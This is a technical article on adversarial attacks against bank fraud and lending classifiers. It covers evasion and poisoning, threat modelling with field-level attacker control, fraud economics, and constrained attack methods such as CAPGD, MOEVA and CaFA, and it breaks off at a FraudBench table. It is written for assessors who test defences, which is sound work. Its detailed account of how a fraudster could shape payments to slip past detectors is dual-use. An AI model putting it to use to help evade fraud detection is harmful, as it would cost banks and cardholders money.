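# Evasion and poisoning attacks on deployed tabular classifiers with delayed labels

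## What evasion and poisoning mean for classifiers of records

A tabular classifier is a model that assigns a class, such as fraud or legitimate, to a record made of named fields. Banks run such models on card payments, lenders on loan applications and network operators on summaries of traffic. The output usually triggers an approval, a block or a review by a person. Anyone who loses money or access when the model works has a reason to make it fail, mainly through evasion or poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a record at decision time so that the trained model misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker influences the data or labels used to train a model so that it later makes mistakes that favour the attacker. Both attacks are harder to notice because the defender often learns a record's true class weeks or months after the decision, and sometimes never learns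 it.

### One card payment, from submission to retraining

Suppose someone enters a card number on an electronics shop's website and tries to spend €180. The card's bank receives a record with fields such as the amount, currency, time, merchant category and country. The bank's system then uses the card's past records to compute further model inputs, called aggregated features, such as the total spent in the last 24 hours. Fraud detection usually relies on these features, as Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), because the same purchase can be ordinary for one customer and strange for another.

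The completed row goes to the model, which in production is usually a set of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the amount above €150? has this card paid this merchant before?) that ends in a number, higher for more suspicious rows. Training adds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model, which often has several hundred trees, sums their numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If this payment scores 0.31 and the bank declines anything above 0.80, the payment goes through.

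The bank does not know right away whether its decision was correct. The cardholder may spot the charge and dispute it, and the bank then labels the record as fraud. If nobody complains, the bank eventually treats the record as legitimate. A declined payment produces no dispute, so the bank may never learn whether it was fraudulent. The label delay is the time between the decision and when the bank learns the true outcome. At some point the bank trains a new model on the records it has labelled and replaces the old one.

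A thief who uses a stolen card at a shop and an hour that suit the victim's habits is evading the model, because this changes the record but not the model. Someone who makes payments so that they enter the next training set as legitimate is poisoning. One payment can do both, as when a stolen-card purchase that the victim never notices evades this month's model and then helps train next month's model to accept similar purchases. Small purchases that build up a reassuring history count as evasion even though they work through stored data, because they change the aggregated features of later payments immediately, without retraining.

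### Spam filters, then images

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early worked-out account of evasion, treating spam filtering as a game between sender and filter. Changing message x into x′ has a cost W(x, x′) for the spammer, and getting it past the filter gives him additional utility ΔU. He looks for the lowest-cost change that gets the message through and makes it only if W(x, x′) is below ΔU. In one experiment, each added word had a cost of 1 and a delivered spam had a utility of 20, which allowed up to 20 extra words per message. A naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence word by word, missed 94 of 481 spams before the attack and all 481 after it, while a filter built to anticipate the spammer missed 93.

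That recovery is an optimistic estimate, because each side knew the other's costs and the spammer knew the filter's parameters. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it. The game also did not settle down when Dalvi and colleagues ran it for many rounds. Words that helped the spammer stopped working after the filter retrained, then became useful again after the spammer stopped using them.

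The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A spam attack from 2008 is closer to the bank's situation because it works through routine retraining. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, assumes an organisation that retrains the SpamBayes filter on incoming mail, perhaps weekly. The attacker sends messages stuffed with ordinary words. The messages are correctly labelled as spam, but training on them raises the spam score of every word they contain, so legitimate mail starts to disappear from the inbox. With 101 such messages, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing from keeping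 the filter. That percentage understates the attacker's effort, because attack mail making up 2% of the messages contained six to seven times as many words as the entire original training set.

The attacker in Nelson and colleagues' study wanted false alarms. A payment fraudster usually wants fraud to pass as legitimate, so he needs fraudulent records labeled legitimate in the training set. Fraud that no one disputes produces such records. Nelson and colleagues did not test this kind of attack but noted that it could be more powerful.

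Lunghi and colleagues doubt that poisoning is practical against fraud detection, because outsiders cannot reach the training set and even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions. The numbers support them on attacks meant to do widespread damage, since 1% of a month's data at a bank that handles a million payments a day is 300,000 payments. But narrower attacks can need fewer records. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a subpopulation, such as all records that match on a few features, where the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of that group.

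Evasion became a large research field through work on images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a barely perceptible change could make a network misclassify a picture, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a one-step method for finding such changes. Its best-known example changes each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

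This literature limits the attacker to an L-p ball. For an input x and a budget ε, the ball is the set of all x′ with

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

When p is infinity, the norm is the largest change to any single input, and when p is 0, it is by convention the number of inputs changed. An adversarial example is any x′ in the ball that the model assigns to the wrong class.

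The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ].

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of its error on the true class y, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input. The attack moves every input by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the ball, the projection Π moves it back in. The attack then repeats these steps. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε.

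### Why the ball does not fit a payment

Mądry and colleagues described the attacker's power by the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. For images, they wanted this set to capture what people see as similar, but payments need a different set.

The first obstacle to limiting changes to a record by a distance ε is that its fields have different units. With ε = 1, the ball around a payment of €180 at hour 23 in merchant category 5732, the code for electronics shops, contains a payment of €181, which is realistic. It also contains hour 24, which does not exist, an amount of €180.004, which nobody can pay, and category 5733, which covers musical instruments. Rescaling the fields makes the numbers comparable, but the ball can still contain impossible records. A useful test must therefore use only feasible records, those that satisfy the same rules as real records.

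Distance is also a poor guide to how much effort a change takes or who would notice it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed", which changes only one field but makes the whole case different. Buying at noon instead of 3 a.m. is a large change in time but takes a thief no extra effort. Attackers keep changes to images small partly so that the true class stays the same, but a purchase with a stolen card is fraudulent at any hour and for any amount because the cardholder did not consent. In lending, by contrast, an applicant who really does raise her income is a better risk, and a model that approves her has made no error. By weighing the effort of each change against the gain, the spam game of 2004 models this aspect of payment fraud better than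 a limit on distance does.

A thief also cannot change many of the inputs, such as the date the account opened or what the victim bought last month. He can shift the aggregated features only by making more payments, and the bank scores each one and may block the card. PGD, by contrast, adjusts every input independently and can reverse any step.

PGD does not work on gradient-boosted trees. Raising the amount from €180 to €181 usually crosses no split threshold in any tree, so the score stays the same. At the few amounts where it does cross one, the score jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so PGD never moves from its starting point. Trees are still vulnerable, because an attacker can submit many variants and keep the ones that pass, or train a surrogate model to imitate the target and test records on that first. Real attackers may not even need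 these methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

### What a 0.2% fraud rate does to accuracy

Because fraud is rare, accuracy is a misleading measure of a fraud classifier. The table shows this for a million payments, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent. It compares a rule that approves every payment with an invented but plausible model, before and after an evasion attack that gets through 90% of the frauds the model previously caught.

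| | Approve everything | Model, no attack | Model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 1,400 | 140 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 0 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Accuracy | 99.80% | 99.66% | 99.53% |
| Recall (share of frauds caught) | 0% | 70% | 7% |
| Precision (share of flags that are fraud) | undefined | 33% | 5% |

The useful model is less accurate than no model, and an attack that almost disables it lowers its accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. The damage is obvious in recall and precision. Both depend on the threshold, so model builders often plot one against the other across all thresholds and report the area under the curve, the PR-AUC. Random ranking scores about 0.002 here and perfect ranking scores 1. The more common ROC curve replaces precision with the share of legitimate payments flagged. That share is only 0.28% in this example, which makes 2,800 false alarms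 look negligible beside 1,400 fraudulent payments caught. A bank uses a single threshold, however, so a test should report recall and false alarms at that threshold as well as the PR-AUC.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted records that receive the class the attacker wants. It needs similar care because it can include records the model already misclassified before the attack. In the example, 1,860 of 2,000 frauds get through, a rate of 93%, but the model was already missing 600 of them. Of the 1,400 it used to catch, 1,260 get through, or 90%. The gap between the two rates widens as the model's normal recall falls.

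### The NIST taxonomy and the gaps in the research

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may want to make the system useless to others (availability), get a wrong output that serves the attacker (integrity), or extract information about the training data or the model (privacy). The capabilities are control over training data, labels, model parameters, source code or the records submitted at decision time, and the ability to query the model.

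| Attack | What the attacker typically needs | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of records at decision time | A stolen-card purchase reshaped to score below the threshold |
| Availability poisoning | Control of some training data | Records that make the next model flag honest customers |
| Targeted poisoning | Control of some training data | Records that teach the next model to pass one merchant's payments |
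| Backdoor poisoning | Control of some training data and of later records | An odd pattern of amounts that the next model learns to approve |
| Model poisoning | Control of model parameters | A tampered update from one bank in a jointly trained model |
| Model extraction | Query access | Test payments that reveal how the model decides |

A backdoor is a planted association that makes a model output the attacker's chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Grey-box attackers who know which features the model uses are particularly important in finance, where the system computes features before the model receives any input.

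The taxonomy separates poisoners who can set the labels of their records from "clean-label" poisoners who cannot. Payments fit this distinction awkwardly. The bank writes the label, but largely according to whether the cardholder complains, so a fraudster who holds the account can influence the label by choosing whether to complain.

Research on attacks against records is uneven. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and analysed 53 papers containing 61 attacks. Only five of the papers were about finance. All 53 measured whether the attack fooled the model, and 44 addressed feasibility to some extent, but only 28 enforced relationships between fields. Nineteen tested an attack against a defence, and 15 checked whether records built against one model also fooled another, as an attacker using a surrogate needs them to. Only six examined whether the altered record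 kept its true meaning, though this gap is less worrying for stolen cards, for the reason given above. One study, on credit scoring, was alone in measuring success by the money the bank lost.

The review covers only evasion, so we can't infer anything about poisoning from its counts. Its selection rules also excluded attacks that act before feature extraction, but anyone attacking a payment model has to act at that stage.

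## Writing down what the attacker can change, see and gain

Before testing a tabular classifier, an assessor needs a threat model, which is a written account of what a particular attacker can change, what they know, what feedback they get and what they gain. The right tests depend on the threat model, and a classifier that withstands one attacker may fail against another who has an easier way in.

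### Who sets each field

The assessor starts with the raw record as it reaches the bank, before any system computes further features from it, and writes down whether the attacker, the victim, the institution or a third party sets the value of each field. Two studies from the Politecnico di Milano provide a real record to practise on. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested evasion on customers' online bank transfers, and *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to poisoning. Both list the same eight fields.

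| Raw field | Who sets it | Aggregated features it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Attacker, up to the available balance | Sums, means and standard deviations over windows from 1 hour to 30 days; distance from the customer's usual amount |
| Timestamp | Attacker picks the moment, the bank's clock records it | Every windowed feature, because the time decides which past transfers count |
| Receiving account | Attacker, from accounts he controls | Number and total of transfers to that account; whether it is new |
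| Country of receiving account | Third party (the receiving bank) | Counts and totals per country |
| IP address | Attacker, or victim if malware hijacks the victim's session | Counts and totals per address; whether it is new |
| Country and network of the connection | Third party (the internet provider) | Counts and totals per network; whether it is new |
| Session identifier | Bank | Transfers per session |
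| User identifier | Bank; the attacker only picks the victim | All of them, because it selects the history |

Carminati and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls only the amount and the timestamp. The receiving account usually belongs to a money mule, someone who passes stolen money on, so the attacker has few accounts to choose from, and the victim has sent money to almost none of them before. Paladini and colleagues also let the attacker decide how many transfers to make.

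### Why the attacker can't choose a point in feature space

One of the feature sets in the 2020 study has 27 inputs. Only the amount comes directly from the transfer, and the other 26 are aggregated features. An attack borrowed from image research returns a value for each input. The attacker then has to find a transfer that produces those values, and often none exists.

Suppose a victim has made three transfers in the past 30 days, worth €600 in total, and the attacker sends €900 to a new account. If the bank includes the current transfer in its windows, the model receives a 30-day count of 4, a 30-day total of €1,500 and a mean of €375. Suppose an algorithm then reports that the same row would pass with a 30-day total of €1,000. With €600 already transferred, the attacker can reach that total immediately only by sending €400. But that also changes the amount, lowers the mean to €250 and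 cuts the total paid to the new account, so the model receives a different row and gives it a different score. To keep the €900, the attacker would have to wait until €500 of the victim's transfers had dropped out of the window, and hope the victim made no more in the meantime.

Splitting the money doesn't let him set the features freely either. If he sends €450 twice, he has to get both transfers past the model. The bank scores the first with a count of 4 and a total of €1,050. It scores the second with a count of 5 and a total of €1,500, and by then the receiving account is no longer new.

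An assessor should therefore change raw fields, run the bank's own aggregation code and score the result. Changing the aggregated row directly tests a different attacker, an insider with access to the bank's systems. Carminati and colleagues also examined that case and found that the best of three standard methods succeeded 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of its attacks transferred to another model.

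### What the attacker knows

Paladini and colleagues describe an attacker's knowledge as a tuple of six entries, (F, A, w, D, U, P). The attacker may know each entry fully, partly or not at all.

| Entry | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, the model's features | Full | Full | None |
| A, the learning algorithm | Full | None | None |
| w, its parameters and settings | Full | None | None |
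| D, the training data | Full | None | None |
| U, the victims' past transactions | Full | Partial | Partial |
| P, the update policy (how often the bank retrains) | Full | Full | None |

The 2020 study used five entries and left out the update policy, which matters much more to an attacker who wants to poison the next model. It also included a fourth setting, in which the attacker has the bank's training data but knows nothing about the model.

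"Black-box" is a misleading name for the last column. In both studies this attacker can see some of his victims' past transfers, and he has a set of real bank transfers to train a surrogate model on. In the 2020 experiments, that set was 548,833 transfers from an earlier period at the same bank. Both groups concede that such data is hard to get. A threat model should list it separately, because the tuple covers only what the attacker knows about the target's data, not the data he already has.

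In 2020 experiments on bank fraud, partial knowledge of the detector made little difference to the attacker's success. Against a neural network, the black-box attacker got 85%, 89% and 88% of his submitted frauds through under three plans for how much to steal and how often. When he knew the features, the figures were 88%, 85% and 93%. The white-box attacker got 100% through under every plan, but he could test each transfer on an exact copy of the model and submit only those that passed. The frauds were synthetic and the data came from one bank, so these results are weak evidence about other banks. Still, they suggest that there is little harm in assuming the attacker knows the feature list.

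The entry for the victim's history is more contentious. The Milan attacker reads it in the victim's banking app, after phishing the login details or infecting the device with malware. Carminati and colleagues assume one month of it, which averaged 18 transfers among customers who made more than five a month. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, object that getting this access is much harder than stealing or cloning a card and limits how many victims an attacker can handle. They also cite earlier research in which most fraudsters' first payment with a newly stolen card showed no sign of being adapted to the cardholder's habits. Many card systems compute features from the history of the terminal (the shop's payment point) as well as the card, so watching the cardholder would reveal only part of the input.

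I think the disagreement is mostly about two different products.

A criminal who makes online transfers has to log in to the victim's account, where he can see the transaction history. A card thief needs only the card number, so he can commit fraud without seeing that history. The entry for the attacker's view of the victim's history should therefore be "partial" for transfers and "none" for ordinary card fraud. Malware on a cardholder's phone is rarer and should be listed as a separate attacker.

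### What the attacker hears back, and how soon

The most common feedback is the decision, which arrives within seconds. It is the only feedback in the card-fraud setting of Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues. An attacker targeting an image classifier can send thousands of trial queries before the real one, but in this setting every query is a real payment, and the attacker may lose the card if it fails.

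Other channels reveal more. An attacker who sees the score can tell whether a change helped even when the decision stayed the same. Banks normally keep scores internal, but some fraud-screening services show them to merchants, so a dishonest merchant may see them. A reason code, unlike a bare refusal, distinguishes a decline for insufficient funds from one for suspected fraud. Explanations take longer to arrive but contain more detail. US lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons, generally within 30 days, and those reasons indicate which fields are worth changing. The assessor should list each channel, who can read it and how long it takes.

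Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that investigators may review an accepted payment and block the card afterwards, so the attacker can't be sure which payment led to the block. An attacker with an unlimited supply of cards could avoid this uncertainty by using each card once.

Even so, the attacker usually learns faster than the bank. If cardholders take 30 days to dispute a charge and the attacker tries five payments a day, he will have seen about 150 decisions before the bank gets its first label from a dispute.

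### Replacing distance with cost and gain

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, return to the idea behind the spam game of 2004 and measure changes in money. Their cost function c(x, x′), the counterpart of W(x, x′) in that game, is zero only if nothing changes, and raising a field may cost more than lowering it. In their experiments the total is the sum of the costs of the individual changes. A cost-bounded attacker accepts any feasible record that fools the model and satisfies

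c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ε is now a budget in dollars. This attacker would spend the same on a $10 fraud as on a $1,000 one, so they also define the utility of a successful attack as its gain g minus its cost:

u(x′) = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

A utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if u(x′) is at least τ, the smallest profit he will accept. If his changes don't affect the gain, each record has its own budget of g(x) − τ.

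In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Kireev and colleagues price the changes an attacker could make to a $267 payment. Changing the card type costs $20, the recipient's email $0.50 and the billing country $14. Together the changes cost $34.50, leaving a profit of $232.50. On a $28 payment, also in the slides, the same changes would lose the attacker $6.50.

The bank doesn't know what the attacker really pays for each change, but Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound is enough, since a model that resists an attacker who pays little also resists one who pays more. By the same reasoning, estimates of the attacker's gain should err on the high side. Their own prices are rough, as they took $20 for a card and $10 for a SIM card from darknet markets, assigned $100 to changes in official documents and assumed $0.10 for a change of device. They acknowledge that their defences depend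 on getting the attacker's costs, budget and gains right.

Their attacker can also check whether a record passes before he uses it. A card thief can't, so his calculation has to include failed attempts. If an attempt costs C, pays G when the bank approves it, and succeeds with probability p, the expected gain is

E = pG − C.

Say a thief pays €20 for a stolen card and tries once to use it to buy the €180 item from the electronics shop, which he can resell for €100. If the bank approves 30% of such attempts, he makes an average of 0.30 × 100 − 20 = €10 per attempt. He breaks even at an approval rate of p = C/G = 20/100 = 20%. A defence that cuts approvals from 30% to 19% would make this fraud unprofitable, even though nearly one attempt in five would still succeed.

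The answer depends on what the €20 buys. If the card keeps working until the first decline, the thief can expect p/(1 − p) approvals from it. At 30% that is 0.43 approvals, worth about €43, so he clears €23 per card and breaks even at an approval rate of 16.7%. But an attacker who spends €5,000 on data for a surrogate model needs 500 attempts at a profit of €10 each to earn it back. Kireev and colleagues suggest also subtracting the expected loss from getting caught.

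The bank can lose a lot of money even when the approval rate is below the thieves' break-even point. If thieves misjudge their chances and make 1,000 attempts at an approval rate of 15%, they lose €5,000 between them, but 150 fraudulent purchases worth €27,000 in total go through.

### What practitioners say about access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but not access the model or the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of cases and black-box evasion in 34.6%.

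The number of queries that systems allowed tended towards extremes, with 36.5% allowing none, 15.6% fewer than 100 and 15.5% an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, but 8 of the 11 black-box evasion papers that Grosse and colleagues compared needed that many. An assessor who copies a query budget from the research literature will probably pick one that few real systems allow.

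The survey is only a rough guide for banks, because just 4.8% of respondents, about 13 people, worked in finance or insurance, and the answers cover only the routes that practitioners knew about. The figures on training data need particular care. Outsiders had no access to it in 71.6% of cases, but a customer whose payments feed the next model can influence the training data without having access to it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) lists access control among the reasons practitioners gave for thinking evasion irrelevant, alongside the use case and doubts about the attacker. Access control is a poor reason in payments, because anyone with a card number can submit a record.

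Doubts that attackers use sophisticated methods have better support. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude that real attackers use simple tactics, and they call for threat models based on costs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't read the model's gradients and operators don't design the systems to take outsiders' queries. It favours testing blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model. However, evidence about past attacks is incomplete, because a bank that never learns a payment was fraudulent can't find out how the fraudster shaped it.

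### A completed threat table

The table applies the procedure to card payments at the electronics shop, with one column for an ordinary card thief and one for a criminal with malware on the cardholder's phone. The money figures are invented.

| | Card thief | Malware operator |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | Amount, time, shop, email, device | Amount, time, shop; uses the victim's device |
| Cannot set | Account age, past purchases, the shop's recent fraud rate | Account age, past purchases, the shop's recent fraud rate |
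| Aggregated features he moves | The card's 24-hour count and total; the shop's payment count | The card's 24-hour count and total; the shop's payment count |
| Features (F) | Full, as a cautious assumption | Full, as a cautious assumption |
| Algorithm (A) | General type | General type |
| Parameters (w) and training data (D) | None | None |
| Victim's history (U) | None | Partial, about a month |
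| Update policy (P) | None | None |
| Data of his own | None | Possibly an old set of payments |
| Feedback | Decision in seconds; possible block later | Decision in seconds; the bank's messages to the victim |
| Influence on labels | Indirect: fraud that nobody disputes counts as legitimate | Indirect: fraud that nobody disputes counts as legitimate |
| Cost per attempt | €20 | €60 |
| Gain if approved | €100 | €100 |
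| Break-even approval rate | 20% | 60% |

At these prices, the malware operator needs the bank to approve 70% of his payments to earn the €10 per attempt that the thief earns at 30%. The bank should test its model against him if knowing the victim's habits could plausibly raise his approval rate that far or would let him make larger payments. The cost rows need regular updates. If the price of a stolen card falls from €20 to €10, the thief's break-even approval rate falls to 10%, and a model that was just good enough to deter him no longer does.

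## Testing evasion with records that could exist

Once the threat table is complete, the assessor can look for records that the attacker could submit and that the model misclassifies. The search needs rules that separate feasible records from impossible ones, and its results depend heavily on when it applies them. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, ran the same attack on the same loan model in two ways. Checking the rules after the attack left an average of 3.7 usable records, while building them into the attack produced 2,832.3.

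### Writing the rules

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) defines a small language for such rules. A rule can compare two arithmetic expressions, limit a field to a list of values, or join other rules with "and" or "or". Each rule is also converted into a penalty, a number that is zero when a record satisfies the rule and grows the further the record is from satisfying it. The examples below use fields from the public loan records of Lending Club, a US lending platform.

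| Kind of rule | Loan example | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The amount lies between the smallest and largest on record | Distance outside the range |
| Valid category | The term is 36 or 60 months | Distance to the nearest valid value |
| Immutability | The credit bureau's data stay as they were | Size of the change |
| Inequality | Open accounts do not exceed total accounts | Size of the excess |
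| Equality | The instalment matches the amount, rate and term | Size of the mismatch |

The last rule comes from the standard formula for a loan with equal monthly payments:

I = L · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here L is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 332.14. If the applicant changes the term to 60 months, the instalment must change to 222.44. A record that combines a 60-month term with the old instalment overstates the instalment by 109.70, and no lender's system would produce it.

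This assumes that the rate stays at 1%. Many lenders charge more for longer loans, so an assessor with access to the lender's pricing code should run that code instead of copying the formula.

For their version of the Lending Club data, which has 47 inputs, Simonetto and colleagues wrote 94 range limits and 10 rules relating fields to each other, and froze the 19 fields that the lender controls. They set the range limits at the most extreme values in the training data. This is convenient, but it means a simulated attacker can't ask for even slightly more than any applicant in that data did. The lender's own product limits are a better choice where they exist.

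An evasion test will count impossible records as successful attacks if its rules are too loose, and miss real attacks if they are too strict. Running the rules on genuine records first is an easy check. If many genuine records fail, the rules are probably wrong. For instance, equality rules need a small tolerance because the exact instalment above is 332.1431 and the database stores 332.14.

### Rules mined from the database

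Often nobody has written down the rules that valid records must follow, so *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) mines them from past records as denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that can't all hold at once for a pair of records. To test a new record, CaFA pairs it with a stored one, whose values act as constants. For example, such a rule can forbid a web page where 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. The mining software tolerates a violation rate of up to 1% per rule, so one malformed record doesn't eliminate a useful rule.

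Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the quality of a rule set by its completeness, the share of genuine records that obey every rule, and its soundness, the share of deliberately corrupted records that break at least one. On a set of bank marketing records, higher completeness came with lower soundness.

| Mined rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
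| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They chose the set of 5,000 rules as the best balance. The choice of rules strongly affected how safe the model appeared. CaFA succeeded against the same model about 78% of the time under a loose set of rules and about 30% under a strict one. Some of that drop is real, since the strict rules catch more impossible records. But nearly 12% of genuine customers' records break the chosen rules, so the test also rejects some attacks that would work.

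Even a rule that fits the data perfectly may not constrain an attacker. To measure soundness on the bank records, Ben-Tov and colleagues used four trusted rules from earlier research. One is that students are single and no older than 35, and another is that administrators have secondary education. These two rules fit 99.8% and 100% of the records, respectively, but nothing stops a fraudster from claiming to be a married 40-year-old student. Someone who knows the system should review the mined rules and keep only those that the software or the law enforces.

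Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried their attacks on 11 real phishing pages, editing each page by hand to match the altered record. They could change up to about 55% of the pages to evade the detector. Attacks that used the mined rules did no better than a version that simply changed as few fields as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different kinds of link. The sample is small, but the experiment checked whether the altered records could exist as real pages, not only whether they satisfied another list of rules.

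### One step of constrained PGD

An attack can follow the rules while it runs if it adds a mask and a repair to each PGD step, which then has four parts.

1. **Gradient step.** The attack computes Δ = α · sign(∇L), as in ordinary PGD.
2. **Mutability mask.** It multiplies Δ by a mask m, which is 1 for fields the attacker can change and 0 for the rest.
3. **Budget projection.** It adds the masked change to the record and brings the result back within ε of the original.
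4. **Repair.** It recalculates the fields that depend on others and restores valid categories.

In one line,

x(t+1) = Repair[ Project( x(t) + m ⊙ Δ ) ],

where ⊙ means multiplication field by field.

Suppose the gradient step on the 36-month loan lowers the amount and the instalment and raises the credit score. The mask cancels the change to the credit score. The budget lets the amount fall to 9,500 and the instalment to 320. Repair then replaces 320 with 315.54, the correct instalment for 9,500, and the next step starts from the repaired record. If the gradient step had lowered only the instalment, repair would have restored it to 332.14, leaving the record unchanged.

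The order of the operations matters because the borrower can't edit the instalment directly, but it has to change when the amount does. Applying the mask last would freeze the instalment at 332.14 and make the record infeasible. Repair can also push a field beyond the budget, so the tester should measure the distance again at the end.

Categories cause a less obvious problem. Neural networks usually receive a category as a row of columns, with a 1 in the column for the chosen value and 0 in the others. If a loan's term can be 36 or 60 months, a gradient step might turn (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.1), which matches neither term. FraudBench repairs this by setting the largest column to 1 and the others to 0. But its budget lets each column move by only 0.1, so the original category's column stays the largest and the repair always restores it. Changing (1, 0) to (0, 1) would take ten times that budget.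 A test like this covers changes to numbers but not changes of category, which may be the easiest for a fraudster to make.

### What CAPGD, MOEVA and CaFA add

Simonetto and colleagues' first constrained version of PGD, in 2021, subtracted the penalties from the quantity that the attack tries to maximise:

L(x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, rule).

Ordinary PGD fooled a neural network trained on Lending Club data on 22.20% of the bad loans it tried, but every altered record broke the rules. When a mathematical solver corrected the records, some became feasible, but none of those still fooled the model. The version of PGD with penalties for breaking the rules succeeded on only 9.85%.

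Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that the model had looked fairly safe because the 2021 attack was weak, in particular because its steps shrank on a fixed schedule. Their replacement, CAPGD, starts with large steps and halves them only when progress stalls. It carries over part of each move into the next, repairs the record after every step, and runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. Across four datasets and five kinds of neural network, CAPGD found successful versions of 6,597 records on which the older gradient attacks had failed. It also succeeded on all 132 records on which the 2021 attack had worked.

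When Simonetto and colleagues removed the parts of CAPGD one at a time, removing the repair step made a difference only on Lending Club. One network caught 30.4% of that dataset's bad loans when the attack ran without repair, and 6.3% when repair was included. This is probably because repair works only on rules of the form "this field equals that expression", such as the instalment formula. The rules for the phishing data are inequalities and if-then conditions, so repair has nothing to recalculate.

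MOEVA, the other attack from the 2021 study, doesn't use gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record, which already obeys the rules. In each generation it combines pairs of records, makes random changes to the mutable fields and keeps the records that do best on three measures: the model's score, the distance from the original and the total penalty. On the Lending Club network it succeeded on 97.48% of the bad loans, compared with 9.85% for the gradient attack.

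MOEVA needs only the model's scores, which the bank's own assessor can see, so it also works on decision trees. It succeeded on 41.51% of bad loans against a random forest, which averages the outputs of many trees.

Evolutionary search is slow, and stopping early can make a model look safe. On a set of botnet traffic records, MOEVA succeeded 12.92% of the time after 100 generations, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. The assessor should keep increasing the budget until the success rate levels off.

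The 2024 study therefore combines the two methods in an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. On Lending Club, CAA took between 10 and 83 seconds per run, depending on the network, while MOEVA alone took between 49 and 124. CAA counts a success only if the final record satisfies the rules, is misclassified by the model and stays within the budget.

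CaFA handles fields of different scales and types. It lets each numerical field change by at most a thirtieth of its range, so if loans run from 1,000 to 40,000, the amount can move by up to 1,300. It rounds whole-number fields. For categorical fields, it adds up the gradients over all the steps so far and picks the category with the largest total, so it can switch a loan's term from 36 to 60 months. An optional stage then freezes the least useful field and repeats the attack, up to 30 times, which can halve the number of fields changed. Finally, a solver adjusts as few of the remaining fields as it can until the record obeys the mined rules.

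The solver had failed for Simonetto and colleagues in 2021, but it works better in CaFA because the records it receives already break fewer rules. On phishing data, CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under a type of mined rule that had limited earlier attacks to 60%. The earlier researchers had concluded that the rules themselves made models much harder to fool, but CaFA's result suggests that much of the protection came from the weakness of the attacks. CaFA needs full access to a neural network, so it can't test gradient-boosted trees.

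### The FraudBench comparison

FraudBench, published in August 2026, measures how much the handling of the rules changes the result. It uses four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default rate | Rules |
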